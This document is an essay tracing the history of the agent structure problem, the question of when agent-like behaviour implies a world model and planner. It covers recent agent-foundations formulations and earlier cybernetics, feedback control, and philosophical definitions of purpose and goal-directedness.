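# Historical precursors of the agent structure problem in cybernetics, control theory and decision theory

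## What the agent structure problem asks

The agent structure problem is the question of when a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal organisation of one. Agent-like systems steer events towards some outcome. For example, a chess program reaches checkmate against opponents it has never played, and a rat gets to food after someone has blocked its usual path. From such successes, people readily infer that the system contains a representation of the world, a separate representation of the goal, and a process that uses both to choose actions. The problem is to determine when the behaviour justifies that inference.

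The name "agent structure problem" comes from agent foundations, a small field within AI safety research that looks for mathematical definitions of notions such as agent, goal and optimisation. *Agent structure problem*, by Dovetail, a research group that works on the problem, acknowledges that the question is older than the field. From the 1920s on, researchers in animal psychology, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), control theory, automata theory and decision theory asked versions of it, usually with a particular animal or machine in mind. The modern versions are more explicit about what would count as an answer.

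### Behaviour and structure

A system's behaviour is how its outputs depend on its inputs, and its structure is the internal organisation that produces those outputs. Two systems can have the same behaviour but different structures. For example, bubble sort and quicksort both put a list of numbers in order, so they produce the same output for every list. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass needs no swaps. Given 3, 1, 2, it swaps the 3 with the 1, then the 3 with the 2. Quicksort picks one number, say the 2, puts everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other, and then sorts each side in the same way.

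*Behavior versus structure*, another of Dovetail's pages, relates the distinction to the one between functions and algorithms. Mathematicians treat a function as a set of input-output pairs, so x + x and 2x are the same function. Infinitely many algorithms compute any computable function. Length and running time are properties of these algorithms, and the function has them only indirectly, through the algorithms that compute it. A function may have a fastest algorithm, but it has no slowest one, because anyone can add useless steps to a program. A program's length therefore can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

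An observer sees only a system's responses to the inputs that happened to come up, but the system's mechanism also determines its responses to inputs nobody has tried. Dovetail cares about structure because agent-like behaviour on a sample of inputs may not carry over to new ones, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. The claim about structure is a little too strong. The way of choosing actions carries over, but success also depends on the system's map of the world. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that plans its route well but sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination.

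### The loop and the supposed parts

Most modern versions share a setting with control theory. Two systems exchange signals in turn. The environment is in some state and emits an observation, which may reveal only part of that state. The other system takes in the observation, updates its memory and emits an action; the action changes the environment, which emits a new observation, and so on. With s for the environment's state, m for the memory and a for the action, one turn of the loop is

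m′ = U(m, obs(s)), a = act(m′), s′ = V(s, a),

where U and V are the rules by which the memory and the environment change. The usual word for the system that acts is "policy", which leaves open whether it is an agent. A thermostat is a policy. So is a human chess master, and so is a lookup table, a device that stores a ready-made response for every possible input history. The equations are nearly symmetrical, and nothing in them marks one side as the agent. They also take the boundary between the two sides as given, which is a real simplification for an animal or a robot that is itself part of the world it acts on.

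The structure that researchers hope to infer has three main parts. A world model represents the system's initial uncertainty about which environment it is in and changes as observations arrive. A planning process generates candidate actions and uses the model to predict their results. A representation of values ranks the predicted results, and the system performs the action with the best one. Dovetail's page *Agent* adds a boundary and channels for input and output, and allows the parts to be blurred or mixed together, so a system can have agent structure to a degree.

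The same page gives an informal argument for the world model. A sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment will make them worse in another, so the actions of a policy that succeeds in both must depend on information about which environment it is in. Levine's example of a system that lacks this information is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder still. To keep succeeding after rewirings like this, a system would have to keep track of which mechanism does what. The argument shows that successful actions depend on information, but not that the information sits in a separate part that deserves to be called a model, since a lookup table's responses also depend on past observations.

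Values are harder to infer than models. A driver who turns left at every junction may want to reach the sea and believe it lies to the left, or want to avoid the sea and believe it lies to the right. More generally, Levine states that without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a model with a goal.

### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, posted *Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?* on the forum LessWrong on 23 August 2019. It is the oldest post in *Agent-Structure Problem*, the forum's index page on the subject. Garrabrant began by saying that the question was not well specified. He asked whether anyone could define the terms so that the implication was true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he mostly expected that nobody could. An easy but bad solution is to define agent-like behaviour as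 whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, which makes the implication true by definition.

Garrabrant did not count a giant lookup table that plays superb chess as a direct refutation of the conjecture, even though it retrieves its moves without planning. Something had to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent-like search could find the right entries. A program that prints every possible table does not remove the need for such a search, since picking out the good table might require one. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention.

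Garrabrant compared the result he wanted to the good regulator theorem, a 1970 claim about control and models, and to the idea that correlation really does imply causation. The second comparison helps explain the clause about history. When two events are correlated, one expects a causal connection somewhere, perhaps a common cause further back, even if neither event causes the other. A reader tested the clause on the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, asking whether the wasp is an agent or part of an extended agent that did its searching through generations of ancestral wasps. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like architecture, though he suspected that evolution alone might not produce much beyond wasp-like routines.

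The clause protects the conjecture but makes it less useful for prediction. Every thermostat was designed by an engineer, so every thermostat satisfies the clause, but knowing this doesn't tell an observer what the thermostat will do after it is rewired. The same is true of any machine that a clever person built to look purposeful. If the conjecture is meant to help predict what a device will do in new circumstances, it has to require that the structure be in the device itself.

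### Wentworth's version

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth treated agent-like structure as internal to the system. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof, and Wentworth described what he would accept if asked to judge. A proof would assume that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. It would have to show that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for instance, the system grows or steers more powerfully.

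The first statement of the problem did not include the word "robustly". Wentworth added it after a reader, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that simple rules are enough for a system that the rest of the world barely disturbs. Ruthenis was thinking of something more like a thermostat that holds a room's temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it.

Wentworth's test for structure is modularity. The search process and the world model must each be a subsystem that exchanges information with everything else only through its own narrow interface, apart from random noise. The search process takes in a description of a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan. It may use any method to find the plan and need not try every action in turn. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth does not accept a proof that a system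 merely acts as though it had these parts, so he excluded the good regulator theorem and the standard theorems that derive utility maximisation from consistent preferences.

The best objection to this demand is in the comments under the post, where Alex Flint described a planner that never settles on a model. It begins with an arbitrary plan, draws a handful of candidate world models, and scores each against the evidence. It then adjusts the plan slightly to do better under each model, giving more weight to the models that scored well, and repeats with a new handful. Flint argued that this should converge on the same plan as a system that first works out how probable each model is and then plans, but that the planner's overall picture of the world would not be stored anywhere in the computer's memory. He conceded that his version generally needs more computation, and said it would be very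 interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. If he is right, robust success alone is not enough to establish Wentworth's conclusion, and the premise must also include a limit on resources.

Flint also listed things that have far-reaching effects without any apparent planning, such as a virus that makes a whole population cough and a computer running a script that takes over other machines. Adam Jermyn answered that these are not robust, since immune systems adapt and programmers patch the flaw. He found natural selection a harder case. It has something like a model, in DNA adapted to the surroundings, and something like very short-sighted planning, but describing it this way requires so many caveats that Jermyn doubted these were the right concepts.

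### Altair's sketch

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, of 29 April 2024, turns the question into one about filtering. Start with a class of policies and a class of environments, and run every policy π in every environment for t steps. Score each policy by its performance across all of them. Discard those that fall short of the ideal by more than some amount δ, and discard those whose description is longer than n. Let struct(π) be the policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for something like a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair would like a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

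struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε falling towards 0 as the runs get longer and the shortfall smaller. Given a machine-learning model's size, running time and performance, a theorist could then state the least amount of agent structure it must have.

The limit on policy length rules out lookup tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations and so grow exponentially with time. If the limit is too tight, it rules out agents as well. It does not rule out very short rules such as "follow the left-hand wall", which always reaches the exit in a maze without loops. Excluding these requires a varied class of environments in which such rules sometimes fail. A short policy that does as well as a huge table across these environments must have compressed the table somehow, but Altair has no argument yet that the compressed form will contain a model and a planner.

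Performance is also a coarser measure than behaviour. Altair notes that a policy may score well on one goal while pursuing a different but similar one. Even a policy with a very different goal may score well. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), agents whose only goal is to range over many actions and states can perform as well as agents that maximise reward.

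As Altair says, this is a schema and not yet a conjecture. He specifies the types of inputs and outputs for struct, the performance score and the rest, but does not define them, and until someone does there is no statement to prove or refute. For example, if ε equals 1 everywhere, the inequality holds even for a system with no agent structure. Altair also allows that the answer may be negative, and that some policies may perform perfectly in the long run without agent structure. Dovetail would welcome that result too, since it would point to systems that are capable and less dangerous.

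### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens and colleagues (2025) have since proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals, one can compute the environment's transition probabilities from its policy. For example, suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to commit to either "at most k openings in ten pulls" or "more than k", then to pull ten times, and repeats this for every k. A competent agent changes its answer near k = 7, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from where the change occurs. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

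Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to policies that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent only partly observes. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumed only that the agent's average shortfall is small, instead of assuming competence on every goal. Nayebi concluded that if two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, each with high confidence, a policy whose memory does not distinguish them must do badly on at least one.

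These theorems do not give Wentworth what he asked for. Levine remarks that an earlier result in the same line of work leaves open whether, and how, the agent represents the recovered model internally. Nayebi's theorem does constrain the agent's memory, but a lookup table that stores its entire history satisfies it, because it never merges different histories. Nayebi also stresses that the constraint covers only the distinctions that the chosen tasks test.

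### Four questions for every case

The older cases involve torpedoes, marbles, rats and gamblers, and few of the people who studied them were trying to answer Garrabrant's question. We can compare the cases by asking the same four questions about each.

1. What does the observer see? It may be one success, many successes from different starting points, or the response to a deliberate change in the goal or the surroundings.
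2. What structure does the observer infer? Candidates run from a simple feedback loop to a full planner with a model and stored values, and some authors infer only that the system acts as if it had them.
3. What condition rules out trivial systems? Altair uses a limit on length and a variety of environments; without some such condition, a lookup table or a wall-following rule passes for an agent.
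4. What counterexample remains? This would be a system that meets the condition, shows the behaviour and still lacks the structure, as Flint's planner does for Wentworth.

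## The target-seeking torpedo and purpose as feedback

A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism turns when the ship it is chasing turns. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called such a machine intrinsically purposeful and explained its purpose by negative feedback, in which the gap between where the torpedo is and where it should be drives the action that closes it. The seven-page essay became a founding text of cybernetics. It is also an early attempt to define purpose from behaviour alone, though it does not keep strictly to behaviour.

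### The anti-aircraft predictor

The essay came out of a gunnery problem. In the Second World War an anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach the height of its target. By then the aircraft might be two miles from where the gunner had seen it, according to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). Gunners therefore had to aim ahead of the aircraft. They already had "predictors", analogue machines that calculated where to point the gun from soldiers' estimates of the wind and of the target's speed and height. The guns did reasonably well against bombers, which flew slowly and fairly straight, but badly against fighters, whose pilots dodged.

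Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered to help in September 1940, at the height of the air raids on Britain (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He had studied the random movement of dust particles, and he proposed to use similar statistical methods to predict an aircraft's most likely future position from its past ones. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to make these predictions. The device was not a success, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits it with leading Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the gap between an actual and an intended state. For the gunners, this was the gap between the aircraft and the exploding shells. The third author, Arturo Rosenblueth, was a Mexican physiologist. Gary Cziko notes in *The Engineering of Purpose* that Rosenblueth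 had learned how living bodies regulate themselves while working at Harvard with the physiologist Walter Cannon.

A shell receives no signals from the aircraft after it leaves the barrel, so the gunner can only correct the next shot. A homing torpedo can change course during its run, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" makes this difference one of the main divisions in its classification of behaviour.

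### Two ways to study an object

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a "behavioristic" study as one that examines an object's output and how that output depends on the input, deliberately leaving out the object's internal organisation. Output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. In a "functional" study, the internal organisation is the main interest. The two kinds of study correspond to behaviour and structure, although the word "functional" can mislead a modern reader, because a mathematical function describes how output depends on input, which is behaviour.

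"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" applies the same behaviouristic analysis to machines and living things, but finds deep differences in how they function. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines largely of metal. A human eye takes in a scene all at once with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. A television receiver of the 1940s built up its picture point by point, like a retina with a single cone, at about 20 million signals a second. An engineer who wanted a robot that behaved like an animal would have used metal parts and vacuum tubes.

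So the authors did not think that similar behaviour implies similar construction in this sense. Their claim about feedback concerns a more abstract kind of structure, the route that signals take through a system, which a metal device can share with an animal.

### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by repeatedly dividing it in two and keeping the half that interested them. They first divided it by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which controls energy that stays outside it, in the air.

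"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. The makers of a roulette wheel design it precisely to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but it does not move towards any final condition. People use guns to hit things, but hitting is not intrinsic to the gun, which fires just as well at random. The torpedo does have a goal of its own, and engineers called such machines servomechanisms.

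Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers also use "feedback" for an amplifier in which part of the output returns and adds to the input, but this positive feedback does not correct errors. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* uses the term for negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does and signals from the goal hold back output that would overshoot. It calls behaviour controlled in this way "teleological", a word that philosophers had long used for explanation by ends. Such explanation had fallen into discredit because it seemed to require a future goal to cause a present action. A feedback loop does not require this. As Cziko explains in *The Engineering of Purpose*, present causes have present effects, and the causation is circular.

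"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives examples of purpose without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so quickly that nerve impulses from the eye probably could not reach the muscles in time to alter the movement. Someone may also set a machine to run into a lamp even though the machine cannot detect light.

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source to which it reacts, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone as well. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. An animal's senses and internal organisation limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail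 makes no predictions, because it can smell only how far away the source is. According to the paper, the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" infers structure from behaviour here, and the cat shows how easily such an inference can go wrong. Suppose the mouse starts 8 metres due north of the cat and runs east at 3 metres per second, while the cat runs at 5 metres per second. If the cat steers so that the mouse is always due north of it, it must move east at 3 metres per second, which leaves 4 metres per second for moving north. It runs in a straight line and catches the mouse after two seconds, 6 metres to the east. An onlooker would conclude that the cat had worked out where the mouse would be. But the steering rule uses only the mouse's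 present direction, and corrects the cat's course whenever the mouse drifts to one side. The behaviour is therefore predictive by the paper's criterion even though the mechanism need not contain a forecast.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that each division in its classification picks out one feature arbitrarily and that many other divisions would be possible. It uses these divisions partly because they isolate predictive behaviour, which suggests a series of increasingly complex tests for organisms.

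### Interpretation or mechanism

The words "may be interpreted" don't specify who does the interpreting. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" conceded that its definition of purpose was vague and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because of what happens in voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects the goal, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. The paper therefore argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. It added that physiologists who stimulate the motor regions of the brain do not reproduce a voluntary act, and explained that the current activates the pathways to the muscles without activating a purpose.

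This argument is about what goes on inside a person. It supports calling a torpedo purposeful only if something in the torpedo corresponds to the purpose the person selects, and a study that leaves out internal organisation can't establish that.

A few paragraphs later, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", since an object can reach a goal only if signals from the goal direct it at some time. It then describes purposeful behaviour without feedback, which contradicts the first statement if both are taken literally. The phrase "at some time" might reconcile them in the case of the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes and receives no useful signals afterwards. But seeing the frog beforehand is not negative feedback as the paper defines it, because the remaining error does not control the strike.

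The machine that cannot detect light is a harder case because it never receives a signal from the lamp. The person who aimed it did, so one could say that the machine and the person together form a system with feedback. Garrabrant's clause about causal history allows this kind of argument. But a gun and a marksman also form such a system, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that guns are purposeful, on the grounds that the goal isn't intrinsic to the gun.

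A more charitable reading of the essay separates two concepts. "Purposeful" describes how an observer may interpret behaviour, and "teleological" describes behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which is how the essay defines the term at the end. An outside observer can find evidence of feedback. If the ship changes course after the launch, the torpedo turns, but a shell in flight does not. The turn shows that signals from the ship reach the steering during the run, but not that the torpedo has a model of the sea or a stored description of its goal. A microphone on each side and a rudder that turns the torpedo towards the side where the sound is louder would be enough.

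### A loop that never reaches its goal

A system can have negative feedback and still fail. Let g be the goal, x the present position and e = g − x the error. At each step the device moves by k times the error, so the new error is

e′ = g − (x + ke) = (1 − k)e.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. If the error starts at 10, the next few values depend on k as follows.

| k | Error at successive steps | Result |
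|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | approaches the goal from one side |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | reaches the goal in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots by less each time |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | overshoots by more each time |

The error shrinks towards zero only if k is between 0 and 2. When k is 2.5, the device still measures its error correctly and moves in the direction of the goal at every step, but each move overshoots by more than the last. Devices with k = 1.5 and k = 2.5 have the same organisation and differ only in the strength of one connection, yet anyone who judged purpose by success would call only the first purposeful.

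Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light. When the machine overshoots, the light acts on it more strongly from the other side, and it overshoots again. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. The researchers attributed this to inadequate damping, which lets feedback become positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

A delay can have this effect. Suppose k is 1.5 and each correction responds to the error from one step earlier. The errors are then 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25, although the same k worked without the delay. When the error is −5, the device has already passed the goal. Its next correction still responds to the old error of 10 and pushes it 15 units further away, so the feedback is positive for that step.

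"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" notes a striking resemblance between machines with undamped feedback and patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they are asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, their hand swings more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

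This is a bolder inference than the one about the torpedo, and the patient's failure is better evidence for it than success would be. Many mechanisms could bring a glass to a mouth, but fewer would produce swings that grow on the way. Still, the evidence is an analogy, and a fault that made the arm shake harder as it neared the face would also spill the water, without any feedback. The patient also has a purpose but doesn't reach the intended final condition, which is a problem for any definition that identifies a goal by where behaviour ends up.

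### Taylor's objections

By 1950 cybernetics had become a movement, and Wiener had described the 1943 essay as a statement of programme for a large body of experimental work. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought it was time to examine the essay's content, and in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) he objected to most of its definitions.

Taylor began with the definition of behaviour. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had defined it as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that a perfectly still object then "behaves" whenever things around it move, as a milestone does when a cart goes past. He was right about the definition, but the objection is minor, because the milestone supplies no energy and the paper's classification considers purpose only in objects that do. The paper had also acknowledged that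 its concept of behaviour was too broad to be useful until it was subdivided.

Taylor's complaint about "correlation" is more serious. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" relies on the word to define a goal, but uses it only once and never defines it. Taylor observed that in its ordinary sense it means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense, almost any behaviour that comes to an end has a goal. A roulette ball comes to rest in a definite pocket, and a clock that runs down stops with its hands at a definite place on the dial. Yet the paper gives roulette wheels and clocks as examples of machines without a purpose. Only the phrase "may be interpreted" excludes them, so whether they have a purpose depends entirely on the interpreter.

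Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with a collision, an explosion and wreckage on the seabed, and we pick the collision as the goal because we know what the navy wanted. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could reply that the torpedo's course depends on the position of the ship, not the seabed. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether the goal is to hit the ship or to hit the loudest thing in the water, since the torpedo would behave differently under the two goals only if the ship towed a noisemaker.

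Taylor suggested that the idea of negative feedback could be expressed without the margin of error. An object is under such control, he wrote, when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. This is not equivalent to the 1943 definition, because it also covers a boat slowed by the waves it raises, even though the boat has no target speed. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" excludes the boat because it measures error from a goal. That makes its definition the better one, but it also means that the goal has to be identified before the feedback can be.

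### The car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied that October, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed points Taylor had attacked, including their use of "correlation", their statement that a system may reach a final condition, and their distinction between the vague and the general. They remarked that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the essay. They also criticized him for attacking their conception of purpose without offering his own.

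In their best-known argument, which Cziko quotes as an epigraph to *The Engineering of Purpose*, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human driver, guided it.

An analysis that ignores what is inside the car and covers only the behaviour that has occurred can't distinguish a human driver from a tracking device when the cars move in the same way. But the example takes the purpose for granted. Until the moment of impact, a driver who wants to return the man's wallet might follow the same path as one who wants to kill him. The two guidance systems may also differ in situations that haven't come up yet. If the man goes into a house, a human driver may park round the corner and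 wait, while a simple tracking device may drive into the wall. Both are differences in behaviour, so a sufficiently thorough behaviouristic study would find them, but observing one chase is not enough.

### Taylor's own account of purpose

In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he should have said what he meant by purpose, but denied that the omission had weakened his criticisms. He held that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour is a way of getting it. He credited the idea to the philosopher C. J. Ducasse's 1926 paper *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. Ducasse had defended explanation by purposes there, but complained that the psychologist E. R. Guthrie drew the line between purpose and mechanism too loosely.

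Taylor's account requires more internal structure than a feedback loop. Belief and desire are separate states, much like the world model and the stored values that modern researchers look for in an agent. The account also fits the cerebellar patient, who wants to drink and believes that lifting the glass will make that possible, even if the water then spills. It also allows for a difference between how people know their own purposes and how they know other people's, since, as Taylor pointed out, people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

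The weak point in Taylor's account is how little it requires of a belief. He allowed beliefs to be tacit, and said something similar about desires. If a chair collapses under a man, we may say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. But the evidence for the man's belief is that he sat down. If that is enough, then a torpedo that turns left has a tacit belief that the ship is on its left, and Taylor's account no longer excludes the machines he wanted to exclude. To exclude them, he would need a further test for belief, either a fact about internal organisation or a much richer pattern of behaviour.

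### Whether Perry had the thesis in 1917

In a note to the rejoinder, Taylor remarked that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis more than thirty years earlier, even using the same examples, the thermostat and the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Much of Perry's 1917 paper, *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, supports Taylor's remark.

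Perry distinguished a tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to maintain equilibrium. A clock that runs down merely comes to rest. A clock that wound itself whenever its spring ran low would be maintaining something. For systems that maintain a state, he wrote a formula that amounts to

O + E − R = O,

where O is the normal state of the organism, E is the effect of the environment and R is a response that cancels it. A candle flame does not qualify. It regains its shape after a gust of wind, but only because the gust has stopped, and the flame did nothing to counteract it. The governor and the thermostat do qualify. Perry added that it was accidental that human beings had designed automatic heating plants, since the same mechanism might have arisen in the course of nature. He thus looked for the relevant organisation in the device and not in its history.

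Perry had a counterpart to the cat and mouse, an animal pursuing prey through a series of movements that bring no benefit until it catches something. He grouped this with the behaviour of birds that fly south at the first cold of autumn. The birds leave before winter can upset their equilibrium, so negative feedback has no error to correct yet. This example is hard to reconcile with the claim that all purposeful behaviour requires such feedback, and Perry published it 26 years before the claim appeared.

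In Perry's account, the response cancels the disturbance exactly (k = 1 in the numerical example). He did not consider how a loop can go wrong when the response is too strong or too late.

Unlike the later cyberneticians, he also preferred not to call thermostats purposeful. He saw no absolute ground for refusing them the word, and wrote that "the important thing is to distinguish principles, and not to label them," but he preferred to reserve it for behaviour that can change according to its results. One can deduce a thermostat's response from the stimulus and a fixed rule. The response has a constant result, but it does not occur because of that result. Perry argued that a response occurs because of its result only if it occurs when it leads to that result and does not occur when it doesn't. Levine's thermostat fails this condition because, after the rewiring, it keeps giving the response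 that used to warm the room.

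## The marble in a bowl and purpose as plasticity

Perry reserved the word "purpose" for behaviour that can change according to its results. In 1945 E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, collected many examples of such behaviour in living things. Over the next sixteen years Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to turn such observations into definitions that both machines and animals could satisfy. A marble in a bowl seems to meet these definitions too, although few people would say that it has a goal.

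### Russell's marks of directive activity

Russell set out the five marks of goal-directed activity in a chapter of *The Directiveness of Organic Activities*, which the Nature Institute republished as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018).

1. Action normally stops when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism does not reach the goal, action usually persists.
3. The action may vary. The organism may try other methods, or one method may make up for a weakness in another.
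4. The organism can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so the end state is more constant than the method.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

A dung beetle pushes its ball with its long hind legs. If an experimenter cuts both off, the beetle manages quite well with its middle legs and the stumps. Wounds in higher vertebrates close partly because the underlying tissue contracts and partly because skin cells spread over the surface. If one process fails, the other speeds up and the wound heals in the normal time. A flicker, a kind of woodpecker, usually lays five to nine eggs. When someone removed an egg from a flicker's nest every day but always left one behind, the bird laid 71 eggs in 73 days.

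Russell also described what happens when someone else brings about the goal. A beetle struggling on its back stops when it is given something to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells, and one that has received extra blood destroys the surplus. But if an experimenter bleeds a rabbit and quickly returns the same amount, the rabbit does neither. Unless the blood came back too soon for either response to begin, this suggests that the rabbit responds to its current number of red cells and not to the bleeding or the transfusion. Something in the rabbit must therefore vary with that number, though it need not be a stored description of the goal.

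Russell believed that directiveness was a fundamental property of life that no inorganic system shared and that neither mechanism nor human purpose could explain. The fifth mark expresses this belief. Observation can't establish that mark, because a beetle that switches to its middle legs may be following rules that fully determine what it does. The other four marks are observable, and later definitions include versions of them.

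### Three definitions

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff defined goal-directed behaviour as a match between what a system does and what happens around it. He called this match "directive correlation" and described it with four variables. The "coenetic" variable C, at time t₀, is a common cause of the environment's state E and the system's response R at a later time t₁. Together, E and R determine whether the goal event G occurs at t₂. The response is directively correlated with the environment if, over a range of possible values of C, E and R would both change with C and still produce G, while an E from one value of C paired with an R from another would not.

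For example, suppose a footballer shoots at the left, centre or right of the goal. C is the kick, E is where the ball arrives, R is where the goalkeeper's hands are, and G is a save. Only three of the nine possible pairs of E and R produce a save, and a good goalkeeper responds to the kick so that one of those three occurs. A goalkeeper who always dives left and happens to face only shots to the left will save just as many, but there is no directive correlation, because a different kick would not have changed the dive. Sommerhoff's definition therefore depends partly on what would have happened if the kick had been different.

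Sommerhoff's idea of directive correlation influenced cybernetics. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated it in set theory, alongside regulation, on journal pages from 1958 that are listed in ashby.info's index under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*. He used Sommerhoff's variables again in the good regulator theorem of 1970.

In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), Braithwaite considered the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal. For a given initial state, each set of surrounding conditions (he called these "field conditions") leads to a chain of events that may or may not end in the goal. The sets that lead to the goal make up the system's "variancy", and behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. A rat that reaches food whether the left or the right passage is open is plastic in this sense.

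Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) applies to a system whose parts can each be in various states. Suppose the system is in a goal state G, and one part changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel called this a primary variation. The system is "directively organized" if its other parts then change to keep it in G or return it there. His standard example is human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If someone drinks enough to add 3 units of water, the kidneys can remove 3 more units, or remove 2 more while the muscles release 1 less. Nagel allowed for degrees of directive organisation, depending on how many primary variations a system can compensate for.

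*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) summarises this tradition in two definitions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it stays on its way to the outcome by compensating for some range of disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. These definitions don't mention wants, intentions or goals, so they might explain goal-directedness in purely causal terms.

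### The marble passes

A marble placed anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If pushed, it rolls back, and if placed at the bottom, it stays there, much as the beetle stops struggling once it has something to cling to. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that the marble is both plastic and persistent. So is a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such systems the "equilibrium problem".

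The marble's motion can follow the same equation as an error-correcting device. If the bowl is full of thick syrup, the marble's speed near the bottom is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, so that distance shrinks by about the same fraction in each time interval. If e is the distance, this is e′ = (1 − k)e again, and successive measurements of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 could come from either the marble or the device.

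One response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing in 1950 to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed, and Alex Flint's later definition of optimising systems includes a ball in a valley. But the degree is hard to measure. The marble reaches the bottom from infinitely many starting points, so its variancy is larger than that of a rat with two passages. To rank the rat higher, one has to decide which differences between circumstances matter, and one can't decide that by counting circumstances.

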